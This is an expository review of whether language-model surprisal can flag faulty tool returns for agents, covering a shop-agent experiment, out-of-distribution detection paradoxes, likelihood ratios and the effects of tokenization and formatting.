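Failed calls were easy to detect because they raised $S_0$ in every task, and by more than any false value did. The error strings were much shorter than the records, but length doesn't explain the difference, because $S_0$ is a mean per token and scoring only the first token separated the returns just as well. The result is clear, but the problem is easy, since an ordinary program can check whether a return is a well-formed order record without a language model. The score would be more useful for terminal output, which often has no fixed format to check, but Xu and colleagues tested only order records.

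For false payment identifiers, $S_0$ rose in about half of the tasks, as it would by chance, because one well-formed identifier is about as plausible as another when the model knows nothing about the customer. $G$ rose in 30 of the 37 tasks. The true identifier already appeared verbatim in the prefix in 31 tasks, including all 30 where $G$ rose. In the other six, the agent had not yet fetched the customer's profile.

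The mechanism is probably copying. Suppose an identifier ends in seven random digits and each digit is one token. If the model has never seen the identifier, each digit has a probability of about 0.1, and the seven together have a surprisal of about 16 nats whether the identifier is true or false. If the true identifier is in the prefix, the model can copy it, and at a probability of 0.99 per digit its surprisal is only 0.07 nats. A false identifier that differs from the true one starting at the first digit has a surprisal of about 6.8 nats on that digit and about 2.3 on each of the other six, which the model can no longer copy, for a total of about 21 nats. In a record of 400 tokens, this raises $G$ by about 0.05 nats per token. When the true identifier isn't in the prefix, the surprisal of the false one doesn't indicate whether it is true, as with the random ID in the earlier example.

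The results for false statuses look like noise. $G$ rose in 26 of 46 tasks, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning required, because the model often has to combine the customer's words with the shop's policy to see that the status is wrong. In 14 tasks the contradiction depended on the policy, and in six of those $G$ stayed flat, much as it did in the eight tasks where nothing in the prefix constrained the status.

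Dilution is a less likely explanation, because averaging over a long record shrinks a difference but rarely reverses its sign, and $G$ fell almost as often as it rose. The two scores may also partly cancel. If a record lists a completed delivery next to the status "pending", the mismatch is odd even without the conversation, so $S_0$ and $S_1$ both rise and $G$ barely changes. Xu and colleagues point out that $S_0$ can detect a record whose fields are legal one by one but don't fit together. But $S_0$ rose in only 25 of the 46 tasks, so cancellation can't explain all of the misses.

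All of these counts come from comparing a return with the true one, which a working agent never has. The agent would need a threshold on the scores themselves, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often a threshold would flag true returns. For failed calls, $S_0$ rises distinctly enough that a fixed threshold would probably work. For false identifiers, the rise in $G$ would have to exceed the normal variation between customers' records, which is a harder test than a paired comparison.

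Models that judge a tool's output directly also seem to respond to the text more than to its meaning. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which had a changed digit, added or missing digits, or a flipped sign. When the task was only to accept or reject the output, GPT-4 was right in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rejection rate was much more closely related to how many characters differed from the correct answer than to how far off the number was. These models are two years old, and arithmetic differs from order records because the model can often work out the correct answer on its own.

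When the models had to give the answer themselves, they often copied the calculator's mistake and made up a justification for it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes the same tendency in agents, which tend to trust a wrong tool output that carries no error signal, such as a stale cached value of the right type. The shop's false status is this kind of fault, and the likelihood scores were weakest on it.

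### Returns after the fault

The faulty return stays in the context, so Xu and colleagues also scored the returns that followed it. These later returns were byte-for-byte identical whether or not an earlier one was faulty, so their $S_0$ was also identical, and any change in $G$ came from the prefix.

After a failed call, $G$ rose on the next return in all 51 tasks that had a next return. The median rise was 0.085 nats per token, and the middle half of the tasks fell between 0.058 and 0.138. The median rise fell to 0.028 two calls after the fault and 0.008 three calls after. After a false status or a false payment identifier, the median change on the next return was close to zero (−0.0002 and −0.0004 nats, respectively), and $G$ rose in only about half of the tasks.

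Surprisal rose after a failed call even though the later returns were all correct, probably because the missing record would have helped the model predict them. An order record contains names, addresses and item numbers that tend to come up again, and when the error string replaces it, these details first appear in a later return. If so, an alarm on $S_1$ or $G$ would be slightly more likely to flag a good return just after a failure. Two elevated returns in a row would also not be independent evidence that the tool has broken, because the first failure raises the surprisal of the second return even if the tool has recovered.

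### What the model was about to do

Xu and colleagues also measured how each fault affected the model's next decision. After each return, they computed the probability of each of the model's 17 possible actions, which were calling one of the 16 tools or replying to the customer. The model usually gave one action almost all the probability. With true returns, the median entropy over the 17 actions was about 0.005 nats, out of a maximum of $\ln 17 \approx 2.83$, and the entropy was below 0.01 in 31 of the 53 tasks. The other 22 tasks left more room for a fault to have a visible effect.

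In those 22 tasks, failed calls tended to lower the model's action entropy, which fell below 0.01 nats in 15 tasks. The most probable action also changed in 15. An alarm on high action entropy would have missed most of these failures.

The agent usually responded by reading the data again. In the 18 tasks where the probability of re-reading had room to rise, a failed call raised it every time, often from below one half to nearly one. Across all decisions from the fault onward, failed calls changed the most probable action in 28 cases. In 16 of these, the new most probable action was a call that re-read the shop's data, and 14 of those calls looked up the same order again.

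When a model requests a record again after the first request failed, it could be retrying sensibly or imitating its earlier call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on failed tool calls. With the call and its error message in the transcript, the log-probability of writing exactly the same call again rose by 17.38 nats on average. Having the earlier call in the transcript had about six times the effect of the error message. The model's most likely output was the failed call, token for token, in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

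Imitation alone can't explain the retries that Xu and colleagues observed. In their comparison, the same call also preceded the true return, so the model could imitate it in either case, and the difference must come from what the tool returned. Imitation may still contribute, since a successful record removes the reason to ask again and an error message doesn't. An agent that retries by imitation would also repeat a call that failed because of a wrong argument, which is useless.

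False statuses are more worrying. They changed the model's most probable action in 15 cases, and the new action was never re-reading. In nine cases it was a call to a tool that changes the shop's data, and eight of those nine calls were to the same tool. For example, if a shop lets customers cancel pending orders but not delivered ones, a model that sees a delivered order listed as pending can follow the policy correctly and still cancel an order it shouldn't. Two calls after the fault, false statuses had moved the model away from the reference action in ten tasks and towards it in one, close to the figures for failed calls (14 and three).

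By contrast, $G$ usually detected false payment identifiers, but they never changed the most probable action. They could still cause harm later, for instance when the agent uses one to send a refund.

Xu and colleagues say the mismatch arises because $G$ depends on how the returned text compares with the text before it, while the action probabilities depend on the state of the order that the return implies. A true "pending" would have redirected the model just as the false one did, so a sudden shift in the action probabilities is a sign that a return matters, whether or not it is wrong. An agent could still use such shifts by verifying any single return that suddenly makes an irreversible action the most probable one, though Xu and colleagues did not test this rule.

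### How far the results carry

The experiment covers one model, one kind of shop and one tool. The faults came from templates, and none was meant to deceive the agent. Xu and colleagues predict that a plausible note about a return policy, which no other tool could confirm or deny, would affect neither the likelihoods nor the action probabilities. They also predict, without testing it, that an irrelevant return should move $G$ much as a false value does, and that an ambiguous one should leave $G$ unchanged but might spread out the action probabilities.

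The agent also never acted on what it read, because Xu and colleagues replayed the reference actions whatever the model preferred. This ensured that only the faulty return differed between the two versions of a task, but it also means the results don't show whether a faulty return would have made the agent fail. The replayed actions came to differ from what the agent would have done. Two calls after the fault, the reference action was no longer the model's first choice in a third to a half of tasks, even with true returns throughout.

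A larger model might do better on false statuses, because the failure seems to involve reasoning about policy, which larger models do better. But $G$ would improve only if the model applied the policy while predicting the next word of a record. A model that can deduce that an order can't be pending can still give "pending" a high probability. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements on a stronger model, so the misses could be a limit of Qwen3-8B or of the method.

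### Surprisal as a warning of misreading

High surprisal might be useful even when the return is correct, if it warns that the model is about to misunderstand the text. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tested this idea on sentences, without an agent. They asked seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters whether an expression in a sentence was literal or figurative. For example, "caught between a rock and a hard place" can describe a dilemma or a climbing accident. The five datasets covered idioms, metaphors and metonymy, the use of a related name, such as "Washington" for the US government.

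Mi and colleagues computed four quantities for each token of the sentence: its surprisal, the entropy, a surprisal with a penalty for spread-out predictions, and how much the token helps predict the next one. They took the mean and the maximum over the sentence and trained small classifiers on these numbers to predict whether the model would answer wrongly. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, on a scale from 0 to 100.

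The high scores for small models may mean little. On one metonymy dataset, Llama-3.2-1B scored 98.9 with the new features and with each of three simpler baselines. A classifier that always predicted an error would get the same score if the model were wrong about 98% of the time. The identical scores from very different inputs suggest that the classifiers were doing something close to this.

The larger models give a better test because they make fewer mistakes. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average log-probability of the sentence scored 0 on four of the five datasets. With sentence-level features, a neural-network classifier scored between 6 and 34 on these four, while a simpler linear classifier stayed close to 0. When Mi and colleagues computed features around the expression in question, the neural network scored between 12 and 40 on the same datasets. These scores are better than 0 but too low for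 a dependable alarm.

It is also unclear how much surprisal itself contributed. With the neural network, removing surprisal from the features for Qwen2.5-14B raised the score by 7.4 points on idioms and lowered it by 10.2 points on one of the metonymy datasets. Entropy and the measure of how tokens help to predict each other generally mattered more.

The gain from looking at the right phrase suggests a way to score tool returns. The expressions in these datasets were marked by hand, and a developer who knows a tool's fields could similarly pick out the status or the amount and score it alone, without averaging over the rest of the record. Mi and colleagues present their method as suited to models available only through an API, but it needs the probabilities of input tokens, which most hosted models don't return.

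Input surprisal in this study predicts the model's mistakes on sentences that had nothing wrong with them. A high surprisal score on a record doesn't show whether the agent has misread a correct record or correctly read a false one, and these problems need different remedies.

### Other text, and a change of rules

The closest other work on agents does not score tool returns. Oh and colleagues scored the customer's messages. TRACER compares meanings, and that comparison would probably miss a false status because it changes only one word of a long record.

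In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked token probabilities through long research tasks, but for the agent's own text rather than for tool returns. They ran five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on questions that required many web searches. Halfway through a run, none of their measures, including perplexity, entropy and the agent's stated confidence, predicted failure with a mean AUROC above 0.60. On the final step, stated confidence reached 0.85, while perplexity ranged from 0.48 to 0.85 depending on the model and benchmark.

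Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents that abandon one line of search and try another. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent can receive a bad search result, give up on it and still succeed, so tests of surprisal on observations can't rely on whether the run failed to tell whether a particular return was faulty. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves.

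No published study appears to have measured the surprisal of an agent's observations before and after a lasting change in the rules of its environment. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the database never changed and only one return was faulty. The false status is the closest to a rule change, since the model reads a legal value that doesn't fit the conversation. After a real policy change, $G$ would probably be just as unreliable on the first affected record. Nobody appears to have tested whether later records are more informative.

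The available evidence on rule changes is about behaviour. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called AGNI that finds an assumption behind a successful run in a computer terminal, such as where a resource is or how a tool behaves. It then changes the environment so that the assumption fails but the task remains solvable. Agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks across three benchmarks. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to diagnose its cause. The model may have given the output containing this evidence a low probability and not acted on it, or it may never have given that output a low probability. These explanations would call for different fixes, and telling them apart requires the token probabilities.

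An agent can also detect a new rule without measuring surprisal. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) gives an agent an explicit causal model of its environment and a mechanism that fires when recent observations contradict it. In experiments with sets of three or five objects, the rule switched partway through. The mechanism fired before every successful adaptation to the new rule, with 136 firings across five datasets. In four cases it fired correctly, but the agent then settled on the wrong rule or ran out of steps. The paper reports 100% sensitivity, but that figure covers only episodes in which the agent adapted, so it leaves out any in which the rule changed, the mechanism did not fire and the agent kept using the old rule.

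## Why can an out-of-place observation still look probable?

An alarm on high surprisal relies on text from a broken or changed environment being improbable. The false statuses in the shop test showed that a single wrong word can fail to trigger it. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to spot inputs from a different source than a model's training data, have found that a model can even give an entire dataset from another source a higher probability than the kind of data it learned from. Most of their experiments used images, so applying the results to tool returns takes some inference.

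### House numbers among the photographs

In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested fitting a probability model to normal data and flagging any input it assigns a low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with three kinds of image model. One, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. The others were a variational autoencoder and Glow, which converts images into simple random noise through reversible steps.

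The researchers trained the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. All three kinds of model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood (the probability or probability density of an input under the model). Glow's average surprisal was 3.46 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training, and 2.39 bits on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average house number was about 2,300 nats less surprising than the average CIFAR-10 photograph.

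The same thing happened with other datasets. After training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Glow gave a higher likelihood to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training.

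Nalisnick and colleagues trace the paradox to the spread of the pixel values. House-number images have roughly the same average values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they fall inside the range that the model covers. When they made images greyer by moving pixel values towards the middle of the scale, the likelihood of both datasets rose. Images of a single flat colour had the lowest surprisal, at 0.59 bits. The mathematical argument covers only a simplified version of Glow and relies on an approximation, but the greying experiment supports its conclusion.

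### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

A biased coin gives the same result without any neural network. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and an observer knows this probability exactly. Each head has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and each tail 2.30, so the expected surprisal, or entropy, is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.325$ nats per flip.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with exactly 10 tails, so the chance of getting one of them is about 13%, while the chance of getting all heads is about 0.003%. The all-heads sequence has a mean surprisal of 0.105 nats per flip, about a third of the expected value. No other sequence has a lower surprisal, so an alarm that goes off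 only on high surprisal would miss it.

Information theorists call a sequence typical if its mean surprisal is close to the entropy $H$:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For a long enough sequence, nearly all of the probability belongs to typical sequences, although the most probable sequence may not be one of them. An image model can likewise give its highest density to an all-black picture and never produce one.

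The all-heads run is strong evidence of a change if someone might have swapped the coin for one with two heads. The Bayes factor is $1/0.9^{100}$, or about 37,600. Its logarithm is 10.5 nats, which equals the total surprisal of the run and is therefore the maximum under the limit on Bayes factors. Each head contributes only 0.105 nats, which is easy to overlook. A short run is weak evidence, because ten heads in a row happen 35% of the time with the original coin.

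### Predictable because something is broken

Tool returns can also be too predictable, though the examples here are inferences from the coin and the image experiments, with made-up numbers.

Suppose a search tool normally returns ten results with a total surprisal of about 200 nats. If the model gives an empty list a probability of 0.05, that list has a total surprisal of only about 3 nats. An alarm on the sum would rate it as one of the most ordinary returns, even if the search index has crashed. An alarm on the mean would do better, because the list's two tokens average about 1.5 nats. But the longer the tool stays broken, the more predictable its output becomes. After three empty lists, the model might give a fourth a probability of 0.9, and both scores would be low.

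A stale page can also look probable. Suppose every page from a server carries a fresh random ID like the earlier one, with a surprisal of about 22 nats. If a faulty cache returns an old page that is already in the context, the model can predict the whole page, including the ID, by copying it, so the page's surprisal is almost zero. A fresh ID is not evidence of change, but here the absence of its usual 22 nats is the best sign of the fault.

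An alarm based on excess surprisal would miss the stale page, because the model's entropy is also low while it is copying. To catch the repetition, the alarm has to compare the page with earlier pages from the same server. An ordinary program could do this more simply by comparing the two pages character by character. Neither method shows whether the repetition is a fault, since a page reporting on a long-running job may correctly stay the same for an hour.

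### Alarms for low surprisal

A simple remedy is to flag surprisal that is unusually low as well as unusually high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a two-sided test. For a batch of $M$ inputs, they compute

$$\hat\epsilon = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\ln p(x_m) - \hat H \right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average surprisal of the training data. They set the alarm threshold by drawing many batches of normal data that the model had not trained on and choosing a value that 99% of the batches stay below. Estimating $\hat H$ from the model's own samples worked noticeably worse than using training data.

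With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images from SVHN and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. It failed when the foreign data had about the same surprisal as the normal data. PixelCNN trained on clothes gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as pictures of clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each.

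An agent usually has to judge a single observation, so tests on single inputs are more relevant. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested a two-sided score on individual images with a Glow model of CIFAR-10. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that an image from another dataset scores as more suspicious than a CIFAR-10 image. It was 0.96 for flat-colour images, 0.85 for house numbers, 0.69 for traffic signs and 0.46 for celebrity faces, which is slightly worse than guessing.

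These results suggest that a two-sided alarm could catch very simple returns but not out-of-place text of ordinary complexity. Like CUSUM, it would need a separate baseline for each tool, because an empty list is normal from a tool that checks for errors but suspicious from one that lists all of a shop's products.

### Comparison with a background

Other remedies use a second probability for the same input, as the Bayes factor does. Suppose one model describes normal data and another, the background model, describes what foreign data might look like. The score is

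$$R(x) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{background}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)},$$

and a high value suggests a foreign source. If both distributions are exactly right, a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test does better. The gap $G$ from the shop test has this form too, with the bare tool schema as the background.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as a mix of background and meaningful content. In the clothing images, the likelihood correlated strongly (0.85) with the proportion of black pixels. To cancel the background, the researchers trained a second model of the same design on copies of the training data, corrupted by randomly replacing a share of the characters or pixels, usually 10–20%. Corruption destroys most of the content but leaves the overall statistics, so both models should predict the background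 about equally well. The ratio divides the normal model's likelihood by the second model's, so a low score suggests a foreign input.

They also tested the method on DNA, which is closer to text than images are because it is a sequence of discrete symbols. The normal data were 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the foreign fragments came from classes discovered after 2016. The share of G and C letters in a fragment strongly affected its likelihood, and the ratio removed much of that effect. The ratio improved detection, but much less than it did on images.

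Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background. A compressor that stores an input in $L(x)$ bits acts like a model with probability $2^{-L(x)}$, so their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

with both terms divided by the size of the input. They had found that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they depict. When they smoothed random noise into larger and larger blocks of uniform colour, the likelihood rose at every step. Compressed size on its own detected foreign images about as well, or as badly, as the likelihood did.

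This correction would fail on a stale page unless the compressor also had the earlier context. With the page alone, the compressed size would stay the same while the model's surprisal fell, so the page would look even more normal than a fresh one. Language models also predict text much better than ordinary compressors, so the score would be negative for almost every return. A threshold of zero, which Serrà and colleagues suggest as one option, would then flag almost nothing.

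Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, apply the idea to language models. They take a base model, fine-tune a copy on normal text, and compute

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

The base model was trained on a wide range of text, so its probabilities give a rough idea of what else might turn up. In the shop example, it might give "cancelled" a probability of 0.05, while a model fine-tuned on the shop's records might give it 0.002, a ratio of 25. Both models would give a random ID about the same probability, so it would cancel out, as it does in the Bayes factor.

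Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of open-weight models from 2023. In the most striking case, the normal data were newsgroup posts and the foreign data were sentences from the sentiment dataset SST-2. Likelihood alone rated the foreign text as more probable in nearly every pair of one normal and one foreign text, while the ratio ranked nearly every pair correctly. They attribute the reversal to the newsgroup posts being much longer, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole string. Averaging over tokens would probably remove much of that effect, so this is a milder form of the paradox than the one with house numbers.

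The table gives AUROCs for likelihood alone and for the ratio. A value below 0.5 means the foreign inputs usually score as more normal than the normal inputs.

| Experiment | Normal data | Foreign data | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Ren and colleagues | Known bacteria | Newer bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Serrà and colleagues, Glow | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
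| Serrà and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, similar photographs | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Newsgroup posts | SST-2 sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Enron email | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio did worse than likelihood alone on spam text messages, and slightly worse on another set of emails that included their technical headers. Zhang and colleagues explain that deliberate misspellings and structured headers don't resemble ordinary language, so the base model models them poorly. Tool returns may cause the same problem, since many are logs or structured records. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on spam as well, the ratio was almost perfect on all the spam sets reported, which shows that a good model of the foreign data can greatly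 improve detection.

The ratio also worked poorly on short inputs. Zhang and colleagues used a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on maths to try to separate maths problems from general questions. When they computed the ratio on the question alone, the AUROC was 0.21 for one set of general questions and 0.13 for another. Having the model write an answer and computing the ratio on that instead raised these to 0.64 and 0.61. A brief status message from a tool might likewise contain too little text for the ratio to work.

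Zhang and colleagues point out that using a threshold on likelihood alone is equivalent to using a likelihood ratio with a uniform background, the case in which Shannon surprise and the Bayes factor agree. For text, this means assuming that a broken tool returns random characters.

The choice of background can reverse the result. With a fair coin as the background, 100 heads in a row are overwhelming evidence that the 90% coin is still in use, because a fair coin would almost never produce them. With a two-headed coin as the background, the same run favours a change by 37,600 to 1. If every rate of heads is equally likely after a change, the run favours a change by about 370 to 1.

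### Would a perfect model solve the problem?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better training would not remove the paradox, because it does not come only from errors in the models. They reason that whether an event is an anomaly should not depend on how someone writes it down. Its probability density does depend on this, because density measures probability per unit, and the units can change.

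Suppose a tool's response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. The density at $t$ seconds is $e^{-t}$, so a response after one millisecond has a density of 0.999 and a response after one second has 0.37. The instant response looks more normal. Now record the same times on a logarithmic scale. If $f$ is a reversible change of scale, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

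which for the logarithm gives $t\,e^{-t}$. The density of the one-second response is still 0.37, but that of the instant response falls to 0.001. The ranking has reversed, although the events and the information about them are the same and both densities are exactly right.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of events, some reversible re-encoding produces densities in that order. One re-encoding gives every event the same density, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can separate normal events from anomalies. With two or more variables, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of a normal event and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. They conclude that using density to find anomalies relies on an unstated assumption that the encoding is suitable. The proofs show that density-based detection isn't guaranteed to work. It can still work in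 practice, and people are unlikely to choose an encoding designed to defeat the detector.

Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work with a competing explanation, that the paradox comes from model errors. This explanation depends on the assumption that normal and foreign data never overlap, so that a perfect model would give every foreign input a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise makes the two kinds of data overlap. The competing explanation seems plausible for house numbers and animal photographs, which people don't confuse. It is less plausible for agents, because working tools also return empty lists and repeated pages.

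Language models assign probabilities to discrete tokens, so the argument about units doesn't carry over to them directly. If a shop replaced "delivered" with the code "3" everywhere, a perfect model would give the code the same probability it had given the word. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but point out that someone still has to decide which outcomes count as separate, and that this choice changes the probabilities.

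For example, suppose a shop delivers 90% of its orders and cancels 1%, so a cancellation is far more surprising than a delivery. If the shop starts to record which of 200 equally used parcel lockers received each order, a delivery to any given locker has a probability of 0.0045. Every delivery now has a surprisal of 5.4 nats, compared with 4.6 for a cancellation, so an alarm set to catch cancellations would also go off on every delivery. The random ID is an extreme case of the same problem, with one ordinary event divided into 4.3 billion outcomes.

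Le Lan and Dinh also list tokenization, the rules for splitting text into tokens, among these arbitrary choices. For a perfect model, splitting the same string differently would not change its total surprisal, but it would change the mean and maximum per token, because the same total would be spread over a different number of tokens.

Likelihood ratios avoid much of this problem. If a changed shop would also use its lockers equally, the factor of 200 appears in both probabilities and cancels. For continuous data, Le Lan and Dinh note that ratios stay the same under any reversible re-encoding. However, ratios require an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified alternative.

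Even an agent that guesses well can't distinguish two causes that produce the same text, as with the shop's "cancelled". To learn whether an empty list means "no matches" or "the index is down", the agent would have to search for a product it knows is in stock.

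## How much of the surprisal comes from wording and format?

When the shop began to record parcel lockers, every delivery became more surprising, although nothing about the deliveries had changed. Changes in wording and layout can affect almost any tool return in the same way. A server might add a space after each colon, list the fields in a new order, or write "fulfilled" instead of "delivered". Each edit changes the probabilities that the model assigns without changing what happened to the parcel. No published study appears to have measured how much such edits shift the surprisal of an agent's observations, so the effect has to be estimated from arithmetic and from studies of other kinds of text.

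### Tokens and layout

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) distinguishes two ways to define the probability of a string: as a product over its characters or over its subwords. Most modern language models use subwords, so the probabilities they assign depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

Suppose a record contains a random nine-digit reference number. Its total surprisal is $\ln 10^9$, about 20.7 nats, however the tokenizer splits it. A tokenizer that gives each digit its own token produces nine tokens of 2.3 nats each, while one that groups digits in threes produces three tokens of 6.9 nats each. An alarm that triggers when any token exceeds 5 nats would flag the number with the second tokenizer but not the first.

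Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that researchers should treat tokenization as an implementation detail. They distinguish the unit whose surprisal matters from the region of text to score, two choices that studies of reading often merge. For a tool return, the region might be the status field and the unit might be the field's whole value. The value's total surprisal is then the same whether it has one token or four.

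*How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) counts the end of a word as part of the word's surprisal, because a model that has read "cancel" must still predict whether more letters follow. In English prose, a word ends when the next token begins with a space. In an order record, the closing quotation mark ends the value and distinguishes "cancelled" from "cancelled_by_customer".

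The same string can also have many tokenizations. The model's full probability for a string is the sum of the probabilities of all of them, as *Transducing Language Models* (2026) explains. The usual score counts only the one that the tokenizer produces, so it is never lower than the string's true surprisal under the model. The difference should normally be small, since developers train models on the tokenizer's output.

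The same paper also describes how a single space at the end of a prompt can change the tokens that follow, so that the model no longer predicts a continuation that would otherwise be highly probable. An agent's software usually inserts each tool return after a fixed header, so a stray space at the end of that header could raise the surprisal of the first token of every return.

In ordinary prose, the effect of subwords may be minor. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer split only 1.9% to 5.9% of the words in three collections of English reading material. But tool returns are full of identifiers, timestamps and compound field names, which tokenizers split.

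Layout can change the mean surprisal of a record even when its values stay the same. Suppose a compact order record has 20 tokens, 19 with probability 0.99 and a status word with probability 0.002. Its mean surprisal is 0.32 nats. If the server starts printing each field on its own line, adding 20 whitespace tokens with probability 0.99, the mean falls to 0.17 nats. The extra whitespace dilutes the status word's surprisal just as a longer record would. The first line break may also be surprising, but the later ones shouldn't be.

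In JSON, a common format for tool returns, the order of an object's fields has no meaning. If a server listed ten fields in random order, the ordering alone would add $\ln 10!$, or 15.1 nats, to the surprisal of every return. Most servers keep a fixed order, which the model can copy after seeing one or two records.

A fixed field order still determines where the surprisal falls. Suppose the record of a purchase has a status field and a cancellation time, which is empty unless the purchase was cancelled. If the status comes first, "cancelled" has a surprisal of 6.2 nats, and the model then assigns a high probability to the cancellation time being filled in. If the cancellation time comes first, the surprisal falls on that field, and "cancelled" is then almost certain. An alarm on the status field alone would catch the cancellation only if the status comes first.

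*perturber* (2026) is a service that rewrites text without changing its meaning, including by changing whitespace and key order. According to its documentation, key order changes what each field depends on when a model writes structured output. Key order has the same effect when a model reads structured output.

Identifiers and timestamps contribute far more surprisal than most status words. A version 4 UUID, a common type of random identifier, contains 122 random bits, so its surprisal is about 85 nats, more than 13 times that of "cancelled". If the model knows the date but can't predict the time of day, a timestamp in seconds has a surprisal of $\ln 86{,}400$, about 11.4 nats. Adding milliseconds raises this to 18.3, so a software update that added them to the server's timestamps would raise the total surprisal by more than a cancelled order does.

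Some evidence suggests that models are sensitive to formatting details, though it comes from the text they generate, not from their surprisal at text they read. *Lost in Space* (2025) tested language models answering in fixed formats. Formats that look almost identical to a person led to substantially different results, depending on features such as leading whitespace, line breaks and how numbers were written. The effects also varied between model families, so a single correction is unlikely to work for all models.

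### Several wordings for one meaning

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues described a related problem called surface form competition. Strings that mean the same thing divide the probability of that meaning between them, so each can look improbable even when the meaning is likely. Katz gives the example of a model whose probability for the answer "Paris" is split among variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The most probable string may then not express the most probable answer. Katz tries to limit the problem by formatting his prompts consistently.

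If a string $x$ has a single meaning $m$, its surprisal splits into two parts:

$$-\ln P(x) = -\ln P(m) - \ln P(x \mid m), \qquad P(m) = \sum_{x' \text{ means } m} P(x').$$

A string's surprisal is the sum of the surprisal of the event it describes and the surprisal of the wording given that event. Neither can be negative, so a string is always at least as surprising as the event it describes.

Suppose an order lookup fails 1% of the time, and the model expects the error message to say "Order not found" in 40% of these cases. The failure contributes 4.6 nats of surprisal and the wording 0.9. If the tool's developers rewrite the message, and the model gives the new wording a probability of 0.001 among possible error messages, the wording contributes 6.9 nats, more than half of the new total of 11.5.

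Recent evidence on surface form competition comes mostly from multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes ParaEval, a method that scores several paraphrases of each answer option by their total log-probability and keeps the highest score. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, this corrected some wrong answers but also introduced new errors. In one case, the model's choice depended on two nearly identical strings with log-probabilities of −8.2 and −8.1. The paper finds the same pattern on harder tasks and with larger models.

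Adding paraphrases also gives each option more chances to include a short string, which has an advantage when the score is a sum. But length can't explain all the cases where a right answer became wrong. In 25.5% of those cases in English and 37.1% in Spanish, the winning wrong option was at least as long as the best version of the right answer.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason for a model to give paraphrases the same probability, because they are usually similar in meaning rather than identical. "Order not found" might mean that the order never existed, while "This order is no longer available" suggests that it once did. In that case, some of the surprisal that seems to come from wording comes from information about the order.

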